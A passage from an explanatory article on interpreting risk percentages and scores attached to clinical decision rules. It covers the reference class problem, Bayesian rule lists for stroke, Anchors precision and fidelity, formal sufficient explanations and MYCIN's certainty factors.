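A clinician might instead combine the rules like independent test results, starting from the base rate and letting each rule multiply the odds. This gives a risk of more than 99.999%. But the method assumes that, among patients with the same outcome, meeting one rule doesn't make meeting another more likely, which is clearly false for these rules. Someone with seven emergency visits for asthma will also have many asthma diagnoses, and two of the rules include a lack of outpatient care, so the calculation counts much of the same history two or three times.

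Some systems combine the rules in a decision set, which is an unordered collection of rules. *Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets* (Valente, Paredes and Henriques, 2021) describes the usual practice of letting the rules vote or averaging their outputs, sometimes with more weight for rules that were more accurate in the past. The paper's own system weights each rule by its estimated probability of being correct for the particular patient.

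They tested it on three public datasets with sets of 10 rules and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On the heart disease data, the AUC was 0.82 with a plain average, 0.84 with fixed weights and 0.89 with personal weights. Combining rules can evidently improve the ranking of patients. However, the AUC doesn't measure whether a score of 80% means an 80% risk, and Valente and his coauthors say that an averaged result needs calibrating before it is a clinically meaningful probability.

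### The reference class problem

Choosing between 92%, 63% and 84% is an example of the reference class problem. The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866, and *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) applies his description to medicine. Venn observed that everything has countless properties and so belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". Each class can have its own frequency. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem.

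*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) formally defines the reference class problem. It arises when a person belongs to two classes with different frequencies and neither class lies wholly inside the other. The second condition matters for the fourth patient, who also belongs to the class of everyone with at least seven asthma-related emergency visits, where the share was 39 of 51 (76%). The 37 single patients are all inside that class, so there is a reason to prefer their 92%, which is based on the same facts as the 76% plus one more. There is no such reason to prefer either the 37 or the 105, because each group is defined by facts about the patient that the other leaves out.

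Roth and Tolbert point out that no past patient is identical to the current one in every way, so a percentage can't be based only on exact matches. To get enough records, developers have to decide which differences to ignore, and different decisions give different percentages. For the fourth patient, even matching on just the six conditions in the table would leave at most 19 records, and probably only a few. Zhang and Luo also mention that this patient was homeless, which seems important but is not a condition in any of the three rules.

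A statistical model with many inputs has the same problem, since it also groups patients by some features and not others. Stern describes a comparison by Lemeshow and colleagues of two models that predict death in intensive care, APACHE II and MPM II. Across 11,320 patients, the models were about equally good, and their predictions differed by only one percentage point on average. But the two probabilities were 10 to 20 points apart for 19.1% of patients and more than 20 points apart for another 19.8%. The models used 12 and 13 risk factors and had only three in common.

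Stern also shows that two models can disagree in this way without either being wrong. If three of six patients will die, a method that puts two of those three and one survivor in a high-risk group, and the rest in a low-risk group, will correctly report risks of 67% and 33%. There are nine ways to do this, all equally accurate, and no patient is in the high-risk group in all nine. He concludes that individuals don't have one true risk for a model to find, and that a doctor should speak of the risk given certain factors. *On Individual Risk* (2014) uses the term "individualized risk" for a group frequency applied to one member, and leaves open whether this measures an individual's own risk.

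Roth and Tolbert agree that data cannot settle the risk of a single person, but argue that the problem shrinks when a hospital makes thousands of predictions. If two models disagree about many patients, the hospital can treat those patients as a reference class and count what happened to them. The count will show that at least one of the models is wrong about that group and needs correcting, so two models cannot keep disagreeing widely while both fit the evidence.

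Höltgen goes further, arguing that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He says every probability comes from a prediction method, and using one starts with choosing what to look at. In his example, doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably by looking up the frequency among women with a particular genetic mutation. Other doctors could have used a different category. Höltgen thinks neither category is the true one, and that people should choose a method whose predictions add up correctly over the cases they care about.

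This is a good answer for a care manager deciding whom to phone, because she deals with hundreds of patients and needs the predicted number of hospital encounters to match the actual number in the groups she treats differently. It is less useful to the fourth patient, who may want to know whether to believe 63% or 92%. The clinician can say that in three groups of past patients with similar histories, well over half had a hospital encounter, compared with fewer than 2% of all the asthma records. An early review is sensible at either percentage, so the choice between them hardly affects what to do here. It would matter if a costly or risky decision depended on whether the risk was above 80%.

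### One ordered list for stroke

The stroke list by Letham and colleagues avoids conflicting percentages because each patient gets only the percentage on the first line that applies. Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, calculates each percentage only from past patients for whom that line was the first to apply, so no past patient counts toward two percentages.

The data were insurance claims from Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people on low incomes, for 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The software first collected between 2,162 and 2,240 candidate sets of at most two conditions. It then searched for a good list by randomly moving, adding or removing lines. Its scoring favored lists that fit the data and, through a prior (an assumption made before seeing the data), lists that were short and had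 few conditions per line. The prior works against the lucky rules described above, since an extra line must improve the fit enough to outweigh the preference for short lists.

The risk on each line is (patients with a stroke + 1) ÷ (all patients on the line + 2). The formula adds two imaginary patients, one who had a stroke and one who didn't, which shrinks the estimate toward 50% rather than toward the base rate. The effect is negligible for groups of this size. It would change the asthma rule's 12 of 19 from 63% to 62%.

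Each line has a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Readers can interpret it more directly, because given the list and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true share for patients on that line is inside it. Letham and colleagues do not print the number of patients on each line beside the list, so the last column gives rough estimates based on the width of the interval.

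| Line | Stroke risk within a year | 95% credible interval | Patients, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8% to 63.8% | 370 |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8% to 50.7% | 1,100 |
| Transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5% to 28.4% | 350 |
| Carotid blockage and narrowing, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2% to 19.6% | 370 |
| Altered consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2% to 20.2% | 320 |
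| Age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9% to 5.4% | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9% to 9.6% | 4,200 |

Even the smallest group is about 17 times the size of the group behind the asthma rule (12 of 19). The carotid and altered-consciousness lines have almost the same interval, so 16.0% rather than 15.8% is not good evidence of a higher risk.

Doctors already had a simple tool for this job, the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke, transient ischaemic attack or thromboembolism. Letham and colleagues compared their lists with CHADS2 by cross-validation. They split the patients into five parts, built a list on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The average AUC was 0.756 for the lists, 0.721 for CHADS2 and 0.677 for CHA2DS2-VASc, a newer score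 with more risk factors. Random forests, a black-box method, reached 0.774, only slightly higher than the much simpler lists.

The comparison somewhat favors the lists because the software built them from patients in the same database as the test patients, while CHADS2 came from 1,733 people on Medicare, the program mainly for older Americans. When Letham and colleagues repeated the work on the 4,218 men alone, the lists scored 0.738 and CHADS2 0.730, a gap much smaller than the variation between the five test parts. Among the 8,368 women, the lists scored 0.747 and CHADS2 0.717.

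### What the credible interval leaves out

The interval for each line is calculated as if the list were fixed. On the transient ischaemic attack line, it allows for chance in which of the roughly 350 patients had a stroke, but not for the possibility that the software could have chosen different lines. Letham and colleagues say that many equally good lists usually exist and that nobody can tell in advance which one the software will return. The printed list comes from one of five rounds of cross-validation. The lists from the other four overlapped with it considerably, but a patient near a boundary could still be placed in a different group under another list and get a different percentage.

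The software can allow for this by averaging the predictions of all the lists it considered plausible, weighted by how well each one did. That raised the AUC to 0.775, level with random forests. However, the average is not a readable list, so the clinician would lose the explanation. Letham and colleagues suggest that a system could predict with the average and show a few individual lists as examples, but the percentage on a displayed list would then differ from the prediction.

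The interval also doesn't account for using the rules at another hospital. Suppose a clinic's patients with atrial fibrillation have strokes half as often, 7% a year instead of 14%, and that hemiplegia is as common as before among those who have a stroke and among those who don't. The risk on the first line would then be about 40%, far below the interval's lower limit of 53.8%. Letham and colleagues also included only patients with a full year of records after the diagnosis, so the study data may leave out someone who died of a stroke after two months.

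Patients on the same line can differ even when its interval is narrow. The interval for "age 70 or under" is less than two percentage points wide because about 3,000 people are on that line. A man of 45 with no other illness and a man of 70 with diabetes and high blood pressure both get 4.6%, even though CHADS2 would give them zero and two points. The interval reflects the uncertainty in the group's average risk, and both men could have risks well outside it.

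## Precision and fidelity: agreement with the model, not with the patient's condition

The percentages beside the asthma and stroke rules came from past patients' outcomes. Anchor precision, the number attached to a rule from the Anchors method, instead measures how often a model repeats its prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

An early example shows that a rule can have high precision even when the model is wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, tried a forerunner of Anchors on a model that answers questions about photographs. For one photograph, the rule was that if the question contains the word "What", the model answers "banana". The rule held about 95% of the time, even for a question about what the ground was made of. They took this as a clear sign of a fault in the model.

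### How Anchors builds a rule

Call the patient x, an altered version of the patient z, and the model's predictions for them f(x) and f(z). The two numbers that go with an anchor rule are:

- anchor precision = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies the rule
- rule coverage = the probability that z satisfies the rule

*MAnchors* calculates precision and coverage over altered inputs that resemble the one being explained. Other papers calculate coverage over real records, so a coverage of 10% can mean a tenth of the made-up patients or a tenth of the real ones.

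Precision alone is easy to get. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a rule listing everything about one patient would be perfectly precise but useless, because it would apply to nobody else. Anchors therefore sets a minimum precision, often 95%, and looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach it.

The search works by adding conditions one at a time. Take the imaginary woman of 34 with asthma again. Suppose the model rates her as high risk and the minimum precision is 90%. With invented percentages, the steps are:

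1. The software starts with an empty rule, which applies to everyone. It lists conditions that are true of her, such as two or more emergency visits, no inhaled steroid and age under 40.
2. It tries each condition alone. For each one, it generates altered patients who satisfy the condition but differ from her in other ways, and runs the model on them. The model rates 55% of those with two or more emergency visits as high risk, 40% of those with no inhaled steroid, and 12% of those under 40.
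3. None of these reaches 90%, so the software keeps the best condition, the emergency visits, and tries adding each of the others to it.
4. Emergency visits together with no inhaled steroid give 94%. The software keeps sampling until it is sure enough that the true share is at least 90%, then prints the rule. If several rules pass, it prints the one with the widest coverage.

Because the software keeps only the best candidates at each step, it can miss two conditions that do little alone but a lot together.

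Small counts, the main weakness of the asthma rules, matter much less here because the software can generate as many altered patients as it needs. If the minimum precision is 95% and 59 altered patients in a row get the same prediction, the true precision is unlikely to be below the minimum, because a precision that low would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. When the true precision is 96%, the software needs about 1,000 altered patients to be equally sure. Each altered patient requires another run of the model, and *MAnchors* reports that explaining a single input can take several hours in some settings.

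The "high probability" in descriptions of Anchors refers to this sampling, and means that the software has probably estimated the model's consistency well. Running the model more times would make the estimate more precise, but would not add any hospital admissions to the evidence.

High precision and wide coverage together show that a model behaves simply. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model of hospital readmission that combined 400 decision trees, and found that two short rules covered 81% of the inputs with high precision. If a program answers "no admission" for everyone, the empty rule, which has no conditions, has 100% precision and 100% coverage.

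### Altered patients who could not exist

A rule's precision depends on how the software alters patient records. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues take another person's record and overwrite only the values that the rule mentions. If the rule includes pregnancy, the software may take the record of a 70-year-old man with an enlarged prostate and mark him as pregnant. The model has not learned from any such patients, so its output for them is close to arbitrary, but it counts toward the precision as much as any other output.

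Less absurd combinations probably matter more, because there are more of them. In real records, findings tend to occur together. For example, a patient with many emergency visits for asthma is usually prescribed several asthma drugs too. Overwriting a few values breaks these links. The altered records that satisfy a rule can therefore differ a lot from the real records that satisfy it, and the model may be consistent on one group but not the other.

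Different versions of the software also alter inputs differently. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) studied Anchors for text, where a rule is a set of words. As published, the method replaces words outside the rule with similar ones, but the default program examined in the paper gives each of those words a one-half chance of being replaced by a meaningless placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues note that this produces unrealistic sentences, which can cause a model to make errors. Suppose a clinical note reads "patient denies chest pain" and the rule is "chest pain". About half of the altered notes would be missing the word "denies".

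A precision of 96% is therefore incomplete without a description of how the software generated the inputs. A clinician will rarely see one.

### Precision on four health datasets

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested Anchors on four public health datasets. The model for each was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The last three columns of the table give the average results with the minimum precision set to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, in that order.

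| Outcome | Records | Model accuracy | Anchor precision | Rule coverage | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 98.5% | 0.96, 0.97, 0.99 | 29%, 24%, 19% | 2.4, 2.8, 3.7 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 67.9% | 0.91, 0.94, 0.96 | 2%, 1%, 1% | 11.0, 13.9, 16.9 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 97.1% | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 22%, 22%, 18% | 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 520 | 99.4% | 0.93, 0.99, 1.00 | 36%, 21%, 19% | 2.1, 3.2, 3.6 |

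The table shows the usual trade-off, in which a stricter minimum makes the software add conditions, so the rule applies to fewer patients. In the early diabetes data, raising the minimum from 0.90 to 0.99 cut coverage from 36% to 19%.

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, was much harder to explain. At the strictest setting, the average rule had about 17 conditions and applied to about 1% of patients, or roughly 12 of the 1,151. The dataset has only 19 columns, so such a rule comes close to describing one patient. The lengths varied too much for a maximum of 19, so some rules must have had more than 19 conditions, which can happen when a rule sets both a lower and an upper limit on the same measurement.

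The average precision was 0.96 when the minimum was set to 0.99, so some rules must have missed the minimum, presumably because the software outputs its best attempt when no rule passes. Qureshi and colleagues write that Anchors reliably enforces the precision it is set to, but their own retinopathy results fall short at both 0.95 and 0.99. Someone who reads "minimum precision 0.99" in a system's documentation should still check the individual rule's precision.

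Qureshi and colleagues define precision as how often the model's prediction for patients covered by the rule agrees with its prediction for the patient being explained. A few lines later, they describe a perfect score as "100% correct on all covered instances". The two are equivalent only if the model is never wrong. The slip makes almost no difference for early diabetes, where the model was right 99.4% of the time, but a large one for retinopathy.

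### From 96% precision to patients with the disease

Suppose a rule for diabetic retinopathy has a precision of 96%, and that this precision holds for 100 real patients who satisfy the rule. The model then predicts disease for 96 of them and no disease for the other four. Suppose also that the model is right about 68 of the 100, which matches its overall accuracy.

The model then makes 32 mistakes among these 100 patients. If all 32 are among the 96 predicted to have retinopathy, 64 of the 100 have the disease. If the model is wrong about all four patients it predicted to be healthy, those four have the disease. The other 28 mistakes are then among the 96, so 68 of them have it too, for a total of 72. Between 64 and 72 of the 100 patients therefore have retinopathy, and a clinician who read the 96% as the chance of disease would overestimate it by at least 24 points.

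The Caesarean section rules also had an average precision of 0.96 at the loosest setting, and the model they explained was right about 98% of the time. Among 100 patients, if the model predicted 96 sections and made two mistakes, between 94 and 98 patients would have a section. A precision of 0.96 would therefore be nearly correct as the chance of the outcome for this model but badly wrong for the other, and a clinician could not tell from the rule which case applied.

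The number of patients with the disease could also fall outside the range of 64 to 72, because the model's 68% accuracy is an average over all patients and this rule applies to only 1% of them. Of 10,000 patients, 100 would satisfy the rule, and the model would be right about 6,800 overall. If, among those 100, it were wrong about all 96 predicted to have the disease and right about the other four, none of the 100 would have the disease. Its overall accuracy would still be 68% if it were right about 6,796 of the other 9,900 patients, or 68.6%. If it were instead right about the 96 and wrong about the four, all 100 would have the disease. The overall accuracy and the precision together therefore allow any number from 0 to 100.

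The low end seems implausible because a model is often more accurate where its predictions are steady, so its accuracy for these patients may well be above 68%. Checking this requires counting how many patients who satisfy the rule have the disease, which gives the rule's confidence. That would be difficult with these data. The reported accuracy of 67.9% matches 235 correct predictions in 346 test patients, and a rule with 1% coverage would apply to only three or four of them.

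### When the rule changes but the patient hardly does

Qureshi and colleagues also tested whether the rules were stable. They added a little random noise to each patient's values, ran Anchors again, and compared the features in the two rules. Their score is the share of those features that appear in only one rule, so 0 means the rules use the same features and 1 means they share none.

At the strictest setting, the score was 0.47 for early diabetes, 0.56 for retinopathy and 0.70 for breast cancer. The breast cancer rules had about two conditions each. If one of two conditions is replaced, the old and new rules share one feature out of three, and the score is 0.67. So the typical breast cancer rule lost at least one of its two conditions after a change that no doctor would notice.

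Some of this instability comes from the test itself. In the diabetes data, a symptom such as itching is coded 0 for no and 1 for yes, and a rule may contain the condition "itching above 0". If the noise turns a 0 into 0.003, a patient without itching satisfies that condition. Qureshi and colleagues warn that their noise is added without regard to such categories and doesn't represent realistic changes in a patient. Coding can't explain the instability in the breast cancer data, where the features are continuous measurements. But Anchors samples at random, so two runs on identical data could give different rules.

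One of their examples probably contains an error. It shows two rules for what they describe as the same patient before and after the noise, one requiring an age of 47.5 or under and the other an age over 58. An anchor rule has to be true of the patient it explains, and noise this small cannot add a decade to the patient's age.

Instability doesn't mean either rule is false. Many sets of conditions can each be enough to keep a model's prediction the same, and Anchors prints one of them. If a rule for a patient with suspected diabetes leaves out excessive thirst, a doctor cannot conclude that the model did not use it.

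### Rules that guarantee the prediction

Some researchers want to prove what a model will do instead of estimating it from samples. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, set out a strict and a probabilistic standard. Let S be a set of the patient's features:

- S is a sufficient reason if f(z) = f(x) for every possible z that has the same values as x on S
- S is a δ-sufficient reason if the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same values as x on S, is at least δ

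Here δ is the minimum probability, though papers on Anchors often use the same letter for the permitted chance that a rule's precision falls below its minimum. The probability in the second line is the same quantity as anchor precision, but researchers in this field try to calculate it exactly.

For a small model, precision can be calculated by counting inputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a decision tree with three features and 32 possible inputs. If features 1 and 3 keep the values they have in the case being explained, four inputs remain, and the tree gives all four the same prediction, so these two features are a sufficient reason. If only feature 3 keeps its value, 16 inputs remain and 15 of them (93.75%) get the same prediction. Feature 3 alone is therefore enough if the threshold δ is 0.93, but not if it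 is 0.95.

Counting is impossible when a model takes hundreds of continuous inputs, so researchers calculate limits on its output instead. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny neural network with three inputs and two classes. The second and third inputs are held at 1, and the first can be anything from 0 to 1. Working through the network's sums with these values shows that the score for class 1 must lie between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. The network therefore always chooses class 2, whatever the first input is, and no sampling is necessary.

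These proofs still concern only the model. A sufficient reason for a wrong diagnosis guarantees that the model will give the same diagnosis to every patient with the same findings, including those for whom it is wrong.

### Do Anchors' rules meet these standards?

The same paper tested Anchors on 100 images each of handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It checked whether the pixels Anchors chose guaranteed the prediction when the other pixels varied within set limits. The guarantee held for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the traffic signs.

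These results sound worse than they are. Anchors is designed to find rules that hold with high probability, but a rule fails the strict test if a single altered image changes the prediction, even if the rule holds in 99.9% of cases. The results do show that an anchor rule does not mean "these findings always lead to this prediction".

Izza and colleagues ran a fairer test, because they measured Anchors' rules against the 95% minimum precision that Anchors was using. They used seven datasets and applied Anchors to decision trees, for which they could calculate precision exactly. The average precision ranged from 31.6% to 97.3%.

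The only medical dataset of the seven was about skin diseases, and it shows how much the choice of inputs matters. The rules Anchors produced had an average exact precision of 32.9% when it took its samples from the real data. The average rose to 87.2%, still below 95%, when it sampled from artificial data in which every value of a feature was equally common.

The 32.9% needs careful reading, because Izza and colleagues weighted every possible combination of findings equally, and most of these combinations probably never occur in a patient. Anchors had looked for rules that hold among patients resembling the real ones, and its rules may do so. The 87.2% is harder to explain this way, because in that run Anchors sampled under the same assumption as the test. Across the seven datasets, only one average from these matching runs was above 95%.

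The rules also included findings that the tree had not used. A decision tree reaches each prediction along one branch, which tests only some of the findings. In the skin disease data, 58% of the features in Anchors' rules were not on the patient's branch when Anchors sampled from the real data, compared with 43% when it sampled from the artificial data. A doctor looking at such a rule would check facts that played no part in the prediction.

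### The price of a guarantee

The usual argument for probabilistic rules is that strict ones are too long to be useful. A strict rule must keep a finding if leaving it out would change the prediction for even one conceivable patient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* repeats the common criticism that this requirement can make an explanation very large or uninformative.

Results on images support the criticism. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, the proof method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* needed an average of 204 of the 784 pixels to guarantee the model's reading of a handwritten digit. Without that limit, it took about two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a traffic sign, while Anchors took less than a second for either.

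Results differ for simpler models. For the skin disease tree, strict rules averaged 4.4 features, and lowering the guarantee to 95% only shortened them to 4.1. Anchors' rules had 4.8 features in one run and 13.1 in the other. Izza and colleagues also tested naive Bayes classifiers, which combine findings as separate pieces of evidence. On tumor data, strict rules averaged 5.3 features. Requiring only 90% precision reduced this to 3.0, and the exact precision of the shorter rules was still 95.3%. On mushroom data, strict rules averaged 10.7 features, and a 95% minimum cut them to about five.

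A guarantee is easy to obtain for a small tree and very hard to obtain for a neural network. A system that explains a random forest with 17 conditions per rule, as in the retinopathy data, lacks this guarantee, and its rules are still long.

Computing time is another problem. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, which means no known method is fast for all large cases. Izza and colleagues use a shortcut that works in the opposite direction to Anchors. It starts with all the features and tries removing them one at a time, leaving each one out only if the probability stays at or above δ. On trees, this took at most about a hundredth of a second.

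The program can miss a shorter rule, because adding a condition can lower the probability as well as raise it. For example, a set of five features might pass, and so might a set of three of them, while every set of four fails. The program would then stop at five. This was rare in practice. For the skin disease tree at δ = 0.95, 99.3% of the rules contained no smaller passing set.

### Fidelity to the model and to its own numbers

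Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the output of the model it explains. Anchor precision is a local version of fidelity, since an anchor is a rule that can be read as a one-line model giving the same prediction to everyone it covers. Other explanations can also be tested for fidelity, including those from LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that explain a prediction by giving each feature a weight.

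Qureshi and colleagues measured the fidelity of explanations in two ways. Score fidelity is 1 minus the difference between the model's probability and the probability the explanation implies. Decision fidelity is the share of patients for whom the model and the explanation give the same yes-or-no answer. On the retinopathy data, LIME had a score fidelity of 0.83 but a decision fidelity of only 0.54. This can happen when many patients' probabilities are near the cutoff between yes and no. If the model gives 55% and the explanation gives 40%, they differ by only 15 points, but the first counts as disease and the second as no disease. "Fidelity 83%" could therefore appear beside explanations that contradict the model for almost half of the patients.

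SHAP had a score fidelity of 1.000 on all four datasets. This was expected, because for models made of decision trees its weights add up exactly to the model's output. On the retinopathy data, the model was wrong for about 111 of 346 test patients, and SHAP reproduced those wrong outputs as faithfully as the correct ones.

Developers sometimes extract a set of rules from a black-box model so that people can read the rules instead. The rules' fidelity is the share of patients for whom they give the same answer as the model. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, whenever the rules and the model disagree, exactly one is right. Rules with 96% fidelity to a model that is right for 68% of patients must therefore be right for between 64% and 72%. Rules with 80% fidelity to the same model could be right for as few as 48% or as many as 88%. The rules with lower fidelity might be more accurate, so a clinician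 who plans to use the rules directly needs to know their accuracy as well as their fidelity.

Written reports raise a similar problem. If a program turns its calculations into a readable report, someone can check that the report's numbers match the calculated ones. A perfect match is good evidence against copying errors, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. If the program gave the wrong disease a score of 0.85, a report containing 0.85 would still pass the check.

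## Certainty factors and evidence scores: numbers assigned by a knowledge base

A score beside a diagnosis can also come from experts' judgements of how strongly each finding counts for or against a disease. The program combines the judgements that apply to the patient, which doesn't require counting past patients or training a model.

The best-known early example is MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. The doctors who supplied its rules used phrases like "suggests" and "lends credence to", so in the mid-1970s Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed a method of handling uncertainty. It gave each uncertain rule a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for the net evidence for or against the rule's conclusion. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia entry, this method became the standard approach in rule-based systems.

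### How MYCIN calculated certainty

The definitions use two probabilities. The prior is the probability of the disease before a finding is known, and the posterior is the probability afterwards.

- measure of belief = (posterior − prior) ÷ (1 − prior), if the finding makes the disease more likely
- measure of disbelief = (prior − posterior) ÷ prior, if it makes the disease less likely
- certainty factor = measure of belief − measure of disbelief

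The measure of belief is the share of the remaining doubt that a finding removes. If two rules support the same disease with measures of 0.4 and 0.6, the first removes 40% of the doubt and the second removes 60% of what is left. The combined measure is 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.76, whatever the order of the rules.

When one rule's conclusion was a condition of the next, MYCIN multiplied their certainty factors. A chain of three rules with factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 gives 0.196. The program treated anything up to 0.2 as unknown, so it would disregard this chain.

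### A higher score for the less likely disease

Certainty factors measure a change in probability, so they can put two diseases in the wrong order. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, gives an example. The evidence raises disease A from 80% to 90% and disease B from 20% to 80%:

- A: (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.5
- B: (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.75

B has the higher score although A is more likely. In this example many patients must have both diseases, because 90% and 80% add up to more than 100%. The less likely diagnosis can also score higher when the two exclude each other. If the evidence raises the probability of A from 50% to 55% and that of B from 10% to 40%, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.33.

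MYCIN's developers respond to this problem in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. They argue that the program's main task was to identify an organism from a long list, where each organism starts with a low probability, so the certainty factor is close to the posterior probability. A rise from 1% to 50%, for example, scores 0.495. They concede that MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where one of the answers must start at 50% or more. They also accept that if MYCIN had needed a single diagnosis, the one with the highest certainty factor might not have been the best. MYCIN normally produced a group of leading candidates and chose drugs to cover them.

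A reader who knows the prior can convert a positive certainty factor back into a probability:

posterior = prior + certainty factor × (1 − prior)

With a certainty factor of 0.75, the posterior is about 75% if the prior was 1%, 80% if it was 20%, and 87.5% if it was 50%. A certainty factor of 0 means that the evidence did not change the probability, so a disease with a prior of 80% is still 80% likely. These figures assume that the expert who wrote the rule chose a number that fits the definition.

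### What the experts put into the number

The main argument for certainty factors was that doctors could supply them. Adams agrees that most physicians are not used to thinking in probability ratios, and would more willingly decide whether a finding favours a disease and then rate how strongly, from 0 to 10. In January 1976 Shortliffe outlined alternatives, including one that also used prior probabilities. The MYCIN team never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because the program was already making good decisions. Some members also preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule.

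A few certainty factors came from published statistics, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, but most combined probability with the harms and benefits of treatment. For example, one rule suggests treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, though other organisms can infect burns. The experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who read that certainty factor as a probability would overestimate how often the organism is present.

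The number could also reflect the expert's own doubt. The developers admit that 0.2 might mean a fairly precise increase in probability, or that the rule writer saw some connection but was only 20% sure of it. The most common values for uncertain conclusions in MYCIN's roughly 500 rules were 0.8 and 0.2, and the developers suspect that experts used 0.2 because it was the lowest value that would let a conclusion count.

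In emails from 1976, the team argued about how strictly to define the numbers. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, often had trouble deciding which numbers to assign and had settled on a scale with steps of 0.05. Jan Aikins doubted that medicine was exact enough for fine distinctions. She also passed on a Stanford professor's warning that East Coast specialists would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers, and she worried that strict definitions would encourage this. Yu replied that if another doctor had data against a number, the team should know about it. Yu's argument was stronger, because outsiders can correct a number only if they know what it means.

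### Findings that overlap

Adams showed that MYCIN's formula for combining two supporting rules follows from ordinary probability theory if the findings are independent, both among all patients and among patients without the disease. A reader cannot tell from the experts' numbers whether the findings meet these conditions.

Take a disease with a prior of 10% and two findings with measures of belief of 0.4 and 0.6. Alone, the first raises the probability to 46% and the second to 64%. The probability when a patient has both depends on how the findings are related:

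| Relation between the findings | Probability with both |
|---|---|
| Everyone with the second finding also has the first | 64% |
| Independent in the way MYCIN's formula requires | 78% |
| Independent among patients with the disease, and also among those without it | 93% |

Many diagnostic programs make the assumption in the last row. In the first row, the 0.4 adds nothing because it repeats what the second finding already implied. MYCIN would print 0.76 in all three cases.

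Independence can also restrict which measures of belief are consistent with each other. In another of Adams's examples, a disease has a prior of 1 in 11, and a finding with a measure of belief of 0.7 makes it eight times as likely. Suppose a second finding is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease. The two effects then multiply, so the second finding can raise the probability by a factor of at most 11/8, or the combined probability would exceed 100%. That limits its measure of belief to 0.0375 (Adams prints 0.035). An expert who gave the first finding 0.7 therefore could not consistently give the second 0.2.

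In an example about carrying an umbrella, William Clancey, another member of the team, assigned 0.1 for rain to a forecast with a 20% chance of rain, 0.1 to many clouds, and −0.9 to summer. MYCIN's formula combines these into −0.71. Clancey judged that the three facts together warranted 0.5, because he considered clouds and a forecast of rain much stronger evidence in summer than in winter. He concluded that facts that change each other's meaning belong in a single rule with its own number.

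Many weak rules can cause trouble even without such interactions, because ten rules of 0.1 combine to 0.65 and 22 combine to 0.90. A single rule against the disease also sometimes led MYCIN to a wrong conclusion. If eight or nine supporting rules brought the measure of belief to 0.999, one opposing rule with a measure of disbelief of 0.8 reduced the certainty factor to 0.199, just below the cutoff. In about 1977 the team began dividing the difference between the two measures by 1 minus the smaller one, which gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or 0.995, in the same case.

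Shortliffe himself later favored belief networks. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe describe the theoretical and practical limits of certainty factors and conclude that belief networks overcome many of them. A belief network is a diagram of diseases and findings with probabilities attached, and it can show that two findings tend to occur together.

### Why the treatment advice held up

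In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's exact numbers mattered. They ran ten meningitis cases with every rule's certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale, and MYCIN still performed well. The original scale had 1,000 steps. With two steps, the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1.

| Steps on the scale | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same treatment |
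|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The treatment was much more stable than the diagnosis, probably because one drug can cover many organisms. It also helped that inference chains were short and that a single rule often determined the conclusion. Adams had suggested much the same explanation for MYCIN's success, and warned that certainty factors would do worse in many other fields.

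The experiment supports the developers' claim that MYCIN didn't depend on finely tuned numbers. But it used only ten cases, and even with no changes in ten, the Wilson interval for the true share of changed treatments reaches 28%. Rounding mostly keeps strong rules strong and weak rules weak, so the result doesn't show what would happen with numbers from a specialist who disagreed about which rules were strong. If MYCIN recommends the same drug whether a rule has 0.6 or 0.8, a good recommendation isn't evidence that 0.8 was right.

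### Four scales in place of one number

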